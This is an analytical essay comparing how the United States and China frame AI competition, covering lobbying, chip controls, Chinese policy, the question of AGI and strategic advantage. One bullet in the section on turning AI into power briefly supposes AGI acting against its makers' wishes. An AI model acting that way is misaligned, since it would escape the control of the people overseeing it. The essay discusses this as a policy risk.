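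Trump's advisers still described AI as a race, but several of them rejected AGI as its goal. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". For Sacks, winning meant the world running on American chips, software and standards. The White House titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race" and opened it by stating that the United States was racing for global dominance in AI. The administration planned to remove regulatory barriers, discourage state AI laws, speed up permits for data centres and buy more AI for the government, above all for the Pentagon.

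In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme to speed up scientific research by combining AI with federal data and supercomputers. His order compared it to the Manhattan Project "in urgency and ambition". Genesis resembles the commission's proposal of a year earlier mostly in its wording. It gives scientists AI tools for work in fields such as energy and materials, and Trump did not direct the department to build AGI before China.

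By then much of Washington had accepted some form of the claim. According to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, the dominant belief in the capital's AI policy circles is that the first country to reach AGI will gain a decisive strategic advantage. At a congressional hearing in June 2026, members of both parties supported keeping America's lead in AI (Quaggin 2026, *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*).

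Voters are less willing to accept the burdens of the race. *Trump tells Americans not to 'kill the golden goose'* (2026) cites an Annenberg Public Policy Center poll in which 61 per cent of Americans, and 54 per cent of Republicans, opposed a new data centre in their community. The poll does not measure belief in the race, since someone can want the United States to beat China and still not want a data centre next door. But it suggests that the public has not accepted the race as a reason to give up ordinary objections.

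### Research on who promoted the race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge made the best-known case against the frame in an unpublished paper, "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025). In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and that the strong version of this one is promoted almost entirely in the West. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke write in The Wire China that American companies are racing each other to AGI and using the prospect of Chinese AGI to justify it.

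In April 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim followed this with "When the Chips Are Down", a paper on technology companies and investors as power brokers in the race. One of the co-authors wrote Transformer's investigation, which draws much of its material from the paper, and Hashim edits Transformer. The works therefore come from one small group of researchers and do not independently confirm each other.

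Transformer's investigation collects advertisements, testimony, lobbying submissions, job histories and funding records, and arranges them in order. They are good evidence of who claimed that the United States must win an AI race, when they said it, and what they stood to gain. OpenAI, for example, mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Action Plan and linked China to every policy request, including looser copyright rules for training data. This record cannot show that the companies changed officials' minds, because officials who already feared China may have welcomed companies that agreed with them. It also cannot show that the speakers were insincere, and Transformer accepts that some of them are true believers.

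Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also paid for work at CSET and the RAND Corporation, which Transformer lists among the influences on Biden's policy. Transformer discloses this connection and still criticises both institutions.

Other researchers have found the same pattern in different material. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses themes in the Senate's 2023 and 2024 AI oversight hearings and finds that industry witnesses frequently invoked competition and hostility between countries. *AI Arms Race 2.0*, by the AI Now Institute, a critical research group, argues that mixing economic and security goals wins American AI firms the patronage of their own government, and perhaps of others. Hearing transcripts are better evidence than selected striking quotations because a researcher can count what every witness said,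 though they record only what people were willing to say in public.

The companies also disagreed about what the race required. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argued for tighter chip controls because China might otherwise build powerful AI first. Nvidia called the controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each company's position suited its business, and both companies invoked American leadership. It is therefore hard to attribute a single policy to the industry, even if most of it encouraged officials to think in terms of a race.

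### What officials could point to

Defenders of the frame reply that American officials knew about China's ambitions without companies telling them. Beijing had announced its own AI goal for 2030. China's armed forces have been preparing for what they call "intelligentized warfare", and He and Heeks cite Chinese military lawmakers and experts who describe AI as a focal point of competition between major powers. The FBI has named Chinese cyber attacks and spying that use AI as the biggest security threat in this field.

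The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* reports that American intelligence agencies, in their annual threat assessment of March 2026, called China "the most capable competitor" in AI and judged that it aims to displace the United States as the leader by 2030. It also reports that the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies in February 2026. UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* reports that the China commission told Congress later in the year that the Chinese armed forces were seeking Nvidia's best chips.

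Congress has also drawn on its experience with Huawei. On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint investigation of Chinese AI models. According to its foreword, another House committee warned about Huawei and ZTE equipment in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and removing it later cost taxpayers billions. The committees believe Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are spreading through the American economy in the same way. They also find that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. One annex concerns links between the Chinese developer Zhipu and the cyber force of the People's Liberation Army, and another is classified, so outsiders cannot check all the evidence.

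Triolo disputes part of this account. He wrote in 2025 that the companies building China's most advanced models were civilian, with few or no military links. The Pentagon's list and the annex on Zhipu are evidence against so broad a claim, though we can infer little from a listing about how much work a company does for the military.

This evidence gives the United States reasons to protect its networks, limit military exports and watch what Chinese models do, but it does not establish that one country will win AI permanently. Spying, drones and dependence on foreign software are familiar kinds of threat, and a government can respond to them without believing that AI is a race with a final winner. The Cipher Brief, though alarmed about China, plays down the importance of having the best model because armed forces take years to turn a new technology into an advantage in battle. Chorev and Predd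 (2025) go further in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* and describe leading companies in both countries as racing to AGI, though the companies' ambitions do not establish what either government plans to do.

### China as an argument against regulation

Opponents of AI regulation in the United States soon took up a claim that had first been used to support controls on China. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that told Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his main objection was that it regulated models by size and cost instead of by how people used them. The warning about China may have helped build opposition without deciding the outcome.

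The same argument failed in Congress the next year. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* recounts that supporters defended the ban by warning that the country would otherwise lose to China. Senators and state legislators had been hearing about the race for years, but the Senate still removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, and California then adopted a narrower safety law for developers of the largest models.

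Opponents of regulation kept using the argument and spent more money promoting it. The American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race. Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI launched a political fund, Leading the Future, which raised over $100 million to support friendly candidates and oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". The AI Now Institute has also found the argument in debates about antitrust and data privacy, where the link to AI safety or military power is weaker.

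The argument is partly right, because a rule that delayed every new American model by a year, with no equivalent in China, would reduce the United States' lead. How much that matters depends on how long a lead lasts. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* notes that the measured performance gap between the best American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months, and concludes that it makes little sense to give up lasting safety for such a temporary advantage. Supporters of the race can draw the opposite conclusion from the same figures, since a narrow lead is easier to lose.

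The largest test of the race framing came on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that companies slow the growth of AI capabilities, without halting training, so that safety work could keep up. He also wanted to keep restrictions on China's access to advanced AI. Altman and Elon Musk supported him. A few years earlier, Altman's and Amodei's companies had been among those warning most loudly about a Chinese lead.

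Trump rejected the idea within two days. "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" he wrote on 14 September, in a post quoted in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (Scribner, 2026). He added that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and that only China was happy about it. He reduced the claim about AI to a slogan without explaining what the winner would win, and he treated people who wanted to slow down as helping China, whatever their reasons. He also overlooked the part of Amodei's proposal meant to keep China behind.

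Vice President JD Vance told reporters that so many AI firms were begging the government to regulate them that it felt to him like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump claims 'sick conspiracy' on AI benefits China, touts US regulatory power*. Critics of the race frame had long made a similar complaint about the motives of companies that opposed regulation. Large firms can gain from rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow, so the suspicion is reasonable in both cases, but it does not settle whether the risks Amodei described are real.

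A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, criticised "fear-mongering" and confrontation, but news outlets disagreed about his target. Scribner reported his words as criticism of the calls to slow down, and Yeni Şafak as a rejection of Trump's framing. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Says US Already Has The Power To Rein In AI Firms* reported that China was objecting to Amodei's wish to keep restricting Chinese access to technology. None of the three reported that China had welcomed a slowdown, as Trump's post had implied it would.

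### Where Washington departed from the frame

Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips to China, and he brought the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to his summit in Beijing in May 2026. Selling a rival the chips it needs makes no sense if the first country to build AGI will dominate all others. The sales are easier to understand under Sacks's version of the race, in which every Chinese developer who buys from Nvidia is one fewer customer for Huawei.

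Phenomenal World (2025) attributes the change to business interests. Hardware controls had limited American technology companies' earnings, and the companies were looking for markets abroad just as the old consensus that put national security ahead of sales was breaking down. Modern Diplomacy's *The Power of the AI Chip* (2026) describes the H200 decision as a signal of power, which would make it another move in the rivalry. Both explanations fit the sales, and Trump may have had both motives. But the policy is hard to reconcile with a belief that AI will soon decide the contest.

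The administration also acted against a leading American company when the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and stalled the release of its Mythos model, as Scribner notes. A government that put speed above everything else would probably not have done this. Trump evidently wanted to control the companies as well as beat China, and in the September post he boasted of the "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" that Washington already held over them.

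Officials kept the stricter version. After the remote access rule of November 2026, Washington was licensing the sale of some advanced chips to Chinese buyers while restricting those buyers' use of the same chips in Malaysia.

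## How China frames AI: development, security and self-reliance

Chinese leaders also treat AI as a matter of national security, but they define security more broadly than Washington does. Xi Jinping introduced the "holistic national security" concept in April 2014, at the first meeting of a new security commission he chaired. He based the concept on political security, which in practice means the Communist Party's hold on power, and extended it to eleven fields, including the economy, culture, technology and information. Later official lists contain about twenty fields, including AI.

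This breadth makes the Copenhagen School's theory harder to apply, because the theory separates emergencies from ordinary politics. China already counts food supply and culture as security matters, so calling AI one does not set it apart. Beijing's actions are a better sign of securitisation than the labels it uses. The order to undo Meta's purchase of Manus was a clearer case, in the theory's sense, than most Chinese speeches about AI.

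### Growth, control and containment

Chinese policy documents treat AI as a source of economic growth, a risk to political and social order, and a field in which the United States is trying to hold China back. All three views appear in some form in the New Generation AI Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in July 2017.

Most of the plan is about economic growth. The State Council called AI a new engine of economic development and wanted the core industry to be worth more than 1 trillion yuan by 2030. The AI Plus initiative, which the State Council set out in detail in August 2025, has the same emphasis. Its main targets, which China could meet without building the world's best model, are for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030.

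The party's concern with control leads it to see AI as both a tool and a danger. In its 2017 plan, the State Council expected AI to help officials detect threats to public order early, and thought it could be irreplaceable in maintaining social stability. It also warned that AI might disrupt employment, the law and personal privacy. In 2023 regulators required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and ordered a security assessment for services that could sway public opinion. The rules exempt research and products that companies do not offer to the Chinese public, so they restrict what chatbots may say far more than how capable models may become.

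Fear of containment grew later. The 2017 plan already described AI as a new focus of international competition, but Chinese companies could then still buy almost any American chip. The ZTE and Huawei cases and the 2022 chip controls restricted that access. In March 2023 Xi told political advisers that Western countries led by the United States were practising "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" against China.

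Xi Jinping brought the three concerns together in April 2025, when the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, held a study session on AI. He asked for AI development to focus on applications, and for a concentrated effort on high-end chips and basic software so that China would control its own hardware and software. He admitted that China still had weaknesses in basic theory and key technologies. He also spoke of unprecedented risks and called for systems to monitor them and respond to emergencies. The official summary does not set AGI as a goal.

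The Central Committee's proposals for the Fifteenth Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030) continue in this direction. They call for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, basic software and several other fields. The phrase is close to the Copenhagen School's definition of securitisation, and the party applied it to technologies that foreigners can withhold. The proposals also call for AI Plus to be carried out in full.

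These aims can conflict. Censorship rules add to the cost of launching a chatbot, and a company that gives up Nvidia's chips for the sake of self-reliance may have to train its models on worse ones. When Chinese regulators discouraged purchases of Nvidia chips in 2025, they accepted some loss of growth to reduce dependence.

### Who the security language is for

*Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021), political scientist Jinghan Zeng's study of official language about AI, finds that the central government uses security language to win support from local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. China's history of technological weakness and the party's concern for its own safety make this language persuasive, and rivalry with the United States may make it more so. The audience for securitisation in China is therefore wider than the party leadership, even if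 the leadership matters most.

Beijing needs this wider audience because it does not direct AI development as closely as many Americans suppose. In another article that year, Zeng disputed the idea that Beijing commands AI development from the top, and described local governments and firms pursuing their own interests under the national plan. They have good reason to repeat Beijing's language, because a city seeking money for a data centre or a start-up seeking a government contract has a better case if it can present the project as contributing to national security and self-reliance. American companies did much the same when they invoked China to support their own requests.

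Zeng also warns that securitising AI could undermine China's aims for it. Foreign governments read the same documents, so a speech meant to persuade a provincial governor can help American officials argue for more export controls.

### What Chinese military writers see

The most systematic evidence on Chinese military thinking comes from *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a study of 140 articles published between 1988 and 2022. It covers every article in China's largest academic database whose title contains both "intelligent" and "military". Most of the writers were officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics, and most worked for military institutes, universities or companies.

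The articles in the sample discuss the United States more than all other countries combined. Ninety mention it, usually as the standard for measuring Chinese progress or as a model to copy. Interest in AI was slight until 2015, when Chinese strategists began to absorb the Pentagon's "Third Offset" strategy, a plan to keep America's military superiority through new technology, including AI. A second shock came in 2016, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. The most cited article in the sample explains how AlphaGo worked and how an army might use the same methods.

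Hu Xiaofeng of the People's Liberation Army's National Defence University, who co-wrote that article, explained elsewhere why AI worried him more than earlier changes in warfare. He thought an army could catch up in mechanisation by buying better equipment, and in information systems with time. But with AI, he wrote, "Once we can't catch up, we may never catch up", because a war might come first. Hu's fear closely resembles the American belief in an irreversible lead, though he was writing from the side that was already behind.

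The same study traces the 2017 plan, which first alarmed Washington, partly to American documents. Two White House reports on AI in 2016 persuaded many Chinese strategists that the United States was making AI a national strategy, and the State Council produced a similar document the following year.

The articles are mostly about narrowing the gap with the United States rather than overtaking it. Nearly all the writers urge China to act quickly, which is unsurprising because their careers depend on military AI. Li Hao and Du Yanbo are a rare exception, warning that reforms based on a vague understanding of AI could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder" to the armed forces. The sample excludes classified work, does not represent official policy, and ends in 2022, the year ChatGPT was released.

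China's armed forces now describe their modernisation as three overlapping phases, the latest of which is "intelligentisation", the use of AI throughout the military. *China's AI Arsenal* (2026) describes the drones and autonomous aircraft shown at the Victory Day parade in Beijing in September 2025. In January 2025 the armed forces' newspaper published an article about AGI and war, which an American forum later translated as *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*. One of its two authors, from the National Defence University, is also called Hu Xiaofeng. The article appeared in a column that had run to more than 70 instalments by April 2023, so it was one contribution to a long professional discussion rather than an announcement of policy.

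Qi Haotian of Peking University writes in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (2026) that neither side wants to appear weak in military AI, and that each may "win the race but lose security". In his view, China as well as the United States wants to use AI to change the military balance in its own favour, which makes their rivalry worse than an ordinary security dilemma.

### Whether Beijing is racing to AGI

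In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report for the Washington-based Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Jacob Stokes looks at China through four lenses and concludes that none is enough on its own. He calls Chinese policy "a messy and still-developing mix" of all four. He finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but does not guide the Chinese AI community as it guides Silicon Valley, and may never do so.

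Part of the disagreement comes from translation. The usual Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean general-purpose AI. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, makes this point in a newsletter post that Personal Learnings reproduces. He says the term sounds more like "general AI" in measures that Beijing's city government issued in 2023 to promote *tongyong* AI. A Chinese explanation in the same post describes a system that takes in text, images and speech and applies what it has learned to new tasks, and many chatbots could now meet much of that description.

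Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* makes the strongest claim that China is pursuing AGI. It argues that the city of Beijing and other local governments have written AGI into their programmes since 2020, and that AI Plus added national targets linked to AGI. Jamestown Foundation (2025) also finds the term in the 2017 plan, in a passage on "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". That phrase is weak evidence because it describes one research topic in a long document and need not be translated as AGI. A Politburo statement of April 2023 is stronger evidence. It called for attention to developing *tongyong* AI and, in the same sentence, to preventing its risks.

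CSET, the research centre where several people who designed the American chip controls once worked, takes a middle position. It finds that China is ahead in spreading AI through society and has not scaled back its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI. The state supports several routes to AGI, including large language models, AI modelled on the brain, systems that connect brains to computers, and "embodied" AI, which learns through robots and other machines.

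Work on embodied AI is hard to classify as either AGI research or ordinary industrial policy. Its supporters, according to American Affairs, tend to think that larger language models will not lead to AGI and that machines must learn by acting in the physical world. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes a Chinese version of self-improving AI based on this idea. If supporters of embodied AI are right, a robot in a car factory contributes to both AI Plus and AGI research. An American analyst would then underestimate China's pursuit of AGI by looking only for giant data centres, but would exaggerate it by counting every robot as part of an AGI programme.

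Other specialists think the practical aims come first. Chan (2026) told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI as a powerful general-purpose technology, not to achieve AGI (*Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). American Affairs considers this perhaps the most influential view in China and compares it to how people think about electricity. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) likewise finds that China's strategy puts long-term development first.

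Spending also supports this view, though less strongly than it seems to. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* puts the AI spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced for 2026 at $650 billion. In 2025, Alibaba, one of China's largest investors in AI, promised about $53 billion over three years. Chinese companies might spend more if they could buy the chips, so the gap is better evidence of what they can do than of what they want to do.

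Chinese developers have also let anyone download many of their best models. A government that expected the first country with AGI to dominate all others would have reason to stop them. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* attributes this openness to commercial motives, saying that Alibaba wanted customers for its cloud service and DeepSeek wanted to attract researchers. But Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, expects China to stop releasing its most powerful models freely. If he is right, one of the better arguments that China is not racing to build AGI will be much weaker, although a company may also close its models simply to make money.

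Some Chinese company leaders have openly set ambitious goals for AI. Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek to pursue AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named superintelligence as his company's ultimate goal. These goals are better evidence of what Chinese engineers will attempt than of what the Politburo has decided.

This evidence suggests that the Chinese government wants AGI if it is achievable and supports several approaches to developing it, but gives more weight to using AI across the economy. None of it indicates a national crash programme to reach AGI before the United States.

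### Hidden aims and changing aims

China could have a secret AI programme. Rendall and colleagues limit their conclusion to China's behaviour "at any rate in public", and add that neither country yet shows the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. A security specialist quoted by The Cipher Brief points out that China runs models it has not released, so the gap with American models may be smaller or larger than it looks. A programme on the scale of the largest American ones would be much harder to hide than a model, because it would need huge numbers of scarce chips and a great deal of electricity.

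The public documents also have limits as evidence of what Chinese leaders privately believe. Officials write plans to mobilise local governments and make speeches abroad to reassure foreigners, and neither has to reveal leaders' private views. Most outside analysts work from the same few documents, so two of them may agree only because they read the same sentence in the same way.

American conduct may also be changing China's goals. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* (2026) that tighter controls are speeding up China's efforts to build its own technology. Rendall and colleagues worry that China could go further and start racing to superintelligence because Americans keep telling each other that it is already doing so.

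American policy has influenced China's approach to AI before, when the Third Offset strategy and the White House reports of 2016 helped push China towards its first national AI strategy. American pressure probably explains the urgency of China's pursuit of self-reliance better than it explains the aim itself, which is older than the chip controls. There is less evidence that American pressure shaped China's interest in AGI. The Politburo's statement of April 2023 came six months after the chip controls, but also five months after the release of ChatGPT, which may have impressed Chinese leaders more.

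American experts give Beijing new reasons to worry. The CNAS report advises Washington to run an exercise testing when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. Both steps may be prudent, but a Chinese official who had doubted that AGI mattered could still conclude from this advice that the United States might take hostile action over it.

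### The two frames compared

Neither government speaks with one voice, so the comparison below describes tendencies.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose of AI | Keeping a technological and military lead; for some, reaching AGI first | Raising productivity, governing society and catching up militarily |
| Main fear | China takes the lead and uses it against the United States | The United States cuts off key technology, or AI weakens the party's control |
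| Who promotes the frame | Officials, companies and experts, who often disagree in public | The central leadership, with local governments and firms adapting its language |
| Typical measures | Export controls and fewer rules at home | Support for domestic suppliers, content rules and reviews of foreign deals |
| Idea of success | A lead that rivals cannot close | World-class AI in wide use, without dependence on foreign suppliers |

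Americans tend to overestimate how unified China is. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece on AI strategy describes fierce competition among Chinese companies with very different businesses, such as MiniMax, which earns about 70 per cent of its revenue from selling access to its models abroad, and Zhipu, which depends mainly on business customers at home. Americans can also mistake catching up for a bid to dominate, although Beijing encouraged this by announcing that it wanted to lead the world by 2030. Readings differ even within one think tank. Stokes describes a messy mix of aims, while another report, summarised in CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), says that the party sees AI as central to its competition with the United States and is "pursuing every means" to strengthen its position.

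Chinese writers make the same mistake about the United States. Lu Chuanying, writing for China-US Focus, presents American policy as a steady drive for leadership in AGI since the Obama administration. He treats a January 2025 executive order on AI infrastructure as built around Stargate, a vast data-centre project, but President Biden signed the order a week before private companies announced Stargate alongside President Trump. Lu also counts Trump's 2019 order on AI as part of this drive, though it dealt mainly with research funding, government data, technical standards and training. A reader in Beijing would conclude that the United States was following a single plan, when two mutually hostile administrations and several companies each had their own.

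The most common Chinese misreading is about American motives. Xiao (2026), in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, reports a widespread Chinese belief that Washington's security arguments conceal an intention to contain China's development. The belief has some basis, since Jake Sullivan openly said that the United States wanted as large a lead as possible. But it discounts the possibility that American officials sincerely fear Chinese military AI, and it does not easily explain why Washington sometimes loosened its controls to help Nvidia sell chips.

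Xiao also thinks the two countries understand trust differently. Western officials expect rules and transparency to build trust gradually, whereas Chinese officials usually want some trust before they cooperate on anything sensitive. Chinese officials can therefore mistake an American offer to exchange technical information for intelligence gathering, and American officials can mistake a Chinese request to improve relations first for stalling.

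## Whether the first to advanced AI would gain decisive power

The strongest case for racing China rests on the belief that the first country to build AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its usual meaning in 2014. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* quotes his definition, a level of advantage "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Anyone who expects AGI to bring about that result soon has to accept six claims:

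1. AGI is near.
2. Once it exists, AI speeds up its own improvement.
3. The leading country's margin therefore grows.
4. Rivals cannot copy or steal the technology in time.
5. The leader can turn better AI into military and economic dominance.
6. It does so before other countries adapt.

The argument that the first country to build AGI would gain decisive power does not depend on AGI arriving soon. If AI does not speed up its own improvement, a country might still pull ahead by building more data centres, though probably slowly enough for others to respond. But even if AGI arrives soon, the argument fails if rivals can copy the technology or if better AI does not bring dominance.

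Suppose an official thinks each of the six claims is 70 per cent likely if the earlier ones are true. The chance that all of them are true is then about 12 per cent. The official might still be unwilling to ignore that chance of subjugation, so the belief can influence policy even among people who doubt it.

### How soon AGI might arrive, and whether it would improve itself

Forecasts of AGI differ by decades, even among experts writing in the same volume. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects papers commissioned by RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Karl Mueller of RAND does not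 expect AGI before the 2030s. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, assumes it will take 15 to 30 years. Some of the gap arises because they define AGI differently. Brundage, for example, leaves robots out of his forecast.

Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, who gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Forecasts have since moved to earlier dates, and many people now expect AGI within a decade.

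The idea that AI will speed up its own improvement relies on several feedback loops. AI could write better AI software, design better chips and help factories produce more of them, and each gain would make the next one easier. The loops would run at different speeds, since a developer can change software in days but a chip factory takes years to build. Nobody has observed such an acceleration, but more than half of the experts in the survey saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

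AI agents that write code already play a crucial part in AI engineering, and Rendall and colleagues think this is arguably an early stage of such a loop. The evidence supports the more limited claim that agents speed up research by helping engineers work faster. A self-sustaining loop would require each generation of AI to improve the next by a comparable amount, with less and less human help, and no developer has publicly shown this. Even if such a loop appeared in software, testing new ideas would require chips and electricity, and sceptics add that inventions must still go through procurement and production before they change an economy.

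In January 2026 Jake Sullivan, who in 2022 had set the goal of "as large of a lead as possible", published an essay with Tal Feldman that treats these assumptions as open questions. As Observatorio Global's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises it, they ask whether AI is heading for superintelligence, whether breakthroughs are easy to copy, and whether China is really racing for the frontier. Two possible answers to each question give eight possible worlds, and a policy of maximum acceleration suits only some of them. At one extreme, AI teaches itself to become ever smarter. At the other, according to a repost of the essay, Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, it remains "bounded and jagged", excellent at some tasks and poor at others, and its progress eventually hits limits.

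### Whether the lead would last

A lead of a few months could be trivial or enormous, depending on how fast AI improves. If some measure of capability doubles every year, a follower three months behind has about 84 per cent of the leader's capability. If self-improvement cut the doubling time to one month, a leader three months ahead would have eight times the follower's capability. People who expect rapid self-improvement can therefore accept that the gap is narrow today and still think it will be decisive.

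This argument also has an economic version. RAND describes a "decisive economic advantage", which arises when a country uses its AI across the economy, reinvests the gains in better AI and so keeps widening its lead. Forethought examines whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world in this way without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. Leopold Aschenbrenner considers growth of tens of per cent a year plausible in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. At 30 per cent a year, an economy would grow almost fourteenfold in a decade, while one growing at 3 per cent would grow by about a third. But this comparison assumes that the slower country gets almost none of the technology for ten years.

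Recent evidence suggests that followers catch up quickly. Asia Society estimates that the best Chinese models are two to three months behind the best American ones, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14 months, and notes that the gap shrank while Washington was tightening its chip controls. The Cipher Brief gives a similar estimate. Many of China's best models have open weights, so anyone can probably download a model close to the best closed American one after a similar delay.

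However, the gap between released models may not predict the gap between future secret ones. The House committees that investigated Chinese AI believed much of China's progress came from capabilities extracted from American models. If they are right, China is close behind partly because American companies sell access to their best models, and a company that kept its strongest model to itself might pull further ahead. The narrowing gap is good evidence against a lasting lead under present conditions, but weaker evidence against one if a country developed AGI and kept it secret.

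The first country to build advanced AI would find it difficult to keep the technology secret. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work is reviewed in Hatz (2025), *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, points out that Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project. He concludes that key ideas about AI would leak even under security as strict as at Los Alamos. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* argues that a superintelligence project would be at least as hard to protect, because rivals could use both hackers and human agents. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did. Even during those four years, the American monopoly did not give the United States control over the Soviet Union, which blockaded West Berlin in 1948.

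AI companies are less secure than a wartime weapons laboratory. Brundage cites a RAND finding that these companies are years away from reliably stopping skilled state hackers. He also cites a reported breach of OpenAI in 2023 and a Chinese national accused of stealing trade secrets from Google. A thief who obtains a model still needs chips to run and improve it, and Brundage expects computing power to be the main limit on America's rivals. Export controls could therefore preserve part of America's lead even after its secrets were stolen.

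China might even prefer to come second. Mueller suggests that Beijing could let American companies do the expensive pioneering work, copy the results and then put them to use more effectively. QOSHE's *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) argues that the two countries are following different paths towards different goals.

### Turning better AI into power

In a report for CNAS, Jacob Stokes assumes that AGI is possible and asks what it would do to the balance of power. He argues that to gain power from AGI, a country would have to apply it to specific, valuable tasks and do them more cheaply than by other means. An AI system that plans naval supplies as well as an experienced staff adds little if it costs more than the staff. Stokes thinks that in some cases converting AGI into power could prove impossible.

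He identifies five mechanisms by which AGI could change the balance between the United States and China, and other writers have found limits to most of them:

- **Economic growth and production.** AGI could make a country richer and able to manufacture more. CFR's *AI’s Economic Winners*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that the countries with the best models will not necessarily gain the most. The Cipher Brief thinks the advantage goes to whoever spreads AI through its industries first, and that China is probably ahead in this.
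- **Influence over information.** A country might gain control over much of what people around the world read and see. James Fearon, a political scientist who also wrote for the RAND volume, expects AI propaganda to leave people more sceptical and divided, without winning most of them over to one view.
- **New military capabilities.** AGI could improve weapons, planning and cyber operations, but armed forces would need time to build and learn to use what it designed.
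- **Loss of control.** AGI could act against its makers' wishes, and the country that built it might suffer first. AI Frontiers points out that if superintelligence would be strong enough to defeat a superpower, losing control of it would threaten the state that made it.
- **Political effects.** AGI could unsettle the society that adopts it. Stokes advises Washington to prepare programmes that would cushion these effects and protect social cohesion.

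A country could therefore build AGI first and become weaker. Several of these effects also depend on institutions that AGI would not replace quickly. Fearon points out that even with a brilliant new design for drone swarms, a government would still have to build factories, choose suppliers, train units and settle disputes between departments. He thinks the country that uses AI to reform its arms industry might make the greatest military gain, and that this reform would depend more on the quality of its government than on the quality of its AI.

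Better planning would not remove luck from war. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* uses the German invasion of France in 1940 as an example. The plan worked because French and British generals misjudged where the main attack would come, but it could have left the German army surrounded. AGI might find the best available plan, but that plan could still fail.

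### Fearon on nuclear weapons

Both the United States and China have nuclear weapons, and Fearon argues that AGI would not remove the deterrence these provide. Until 1945, a country had to defeat an enemy's army before it could threaten the population behind it. A nuclear state can destroy cities without first winning a battle. North Korea has about 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. By the same logic, even enormous economic growth from AGI would not let one nuclear power safely conquer another.

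To escape nuclear retaliation, a country with AGI would need either a first strike that destroyed all the enemy's nuclear weapons or an almost perfect defence against them. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to work, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation against a real enemy. For illustration, a plan with 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, would succeed only 37 per cent of the time. Fearon argues that even AGI could not reliably estimate the odds of success. The target could lower those odds by using decoys or moving its weapons at random.

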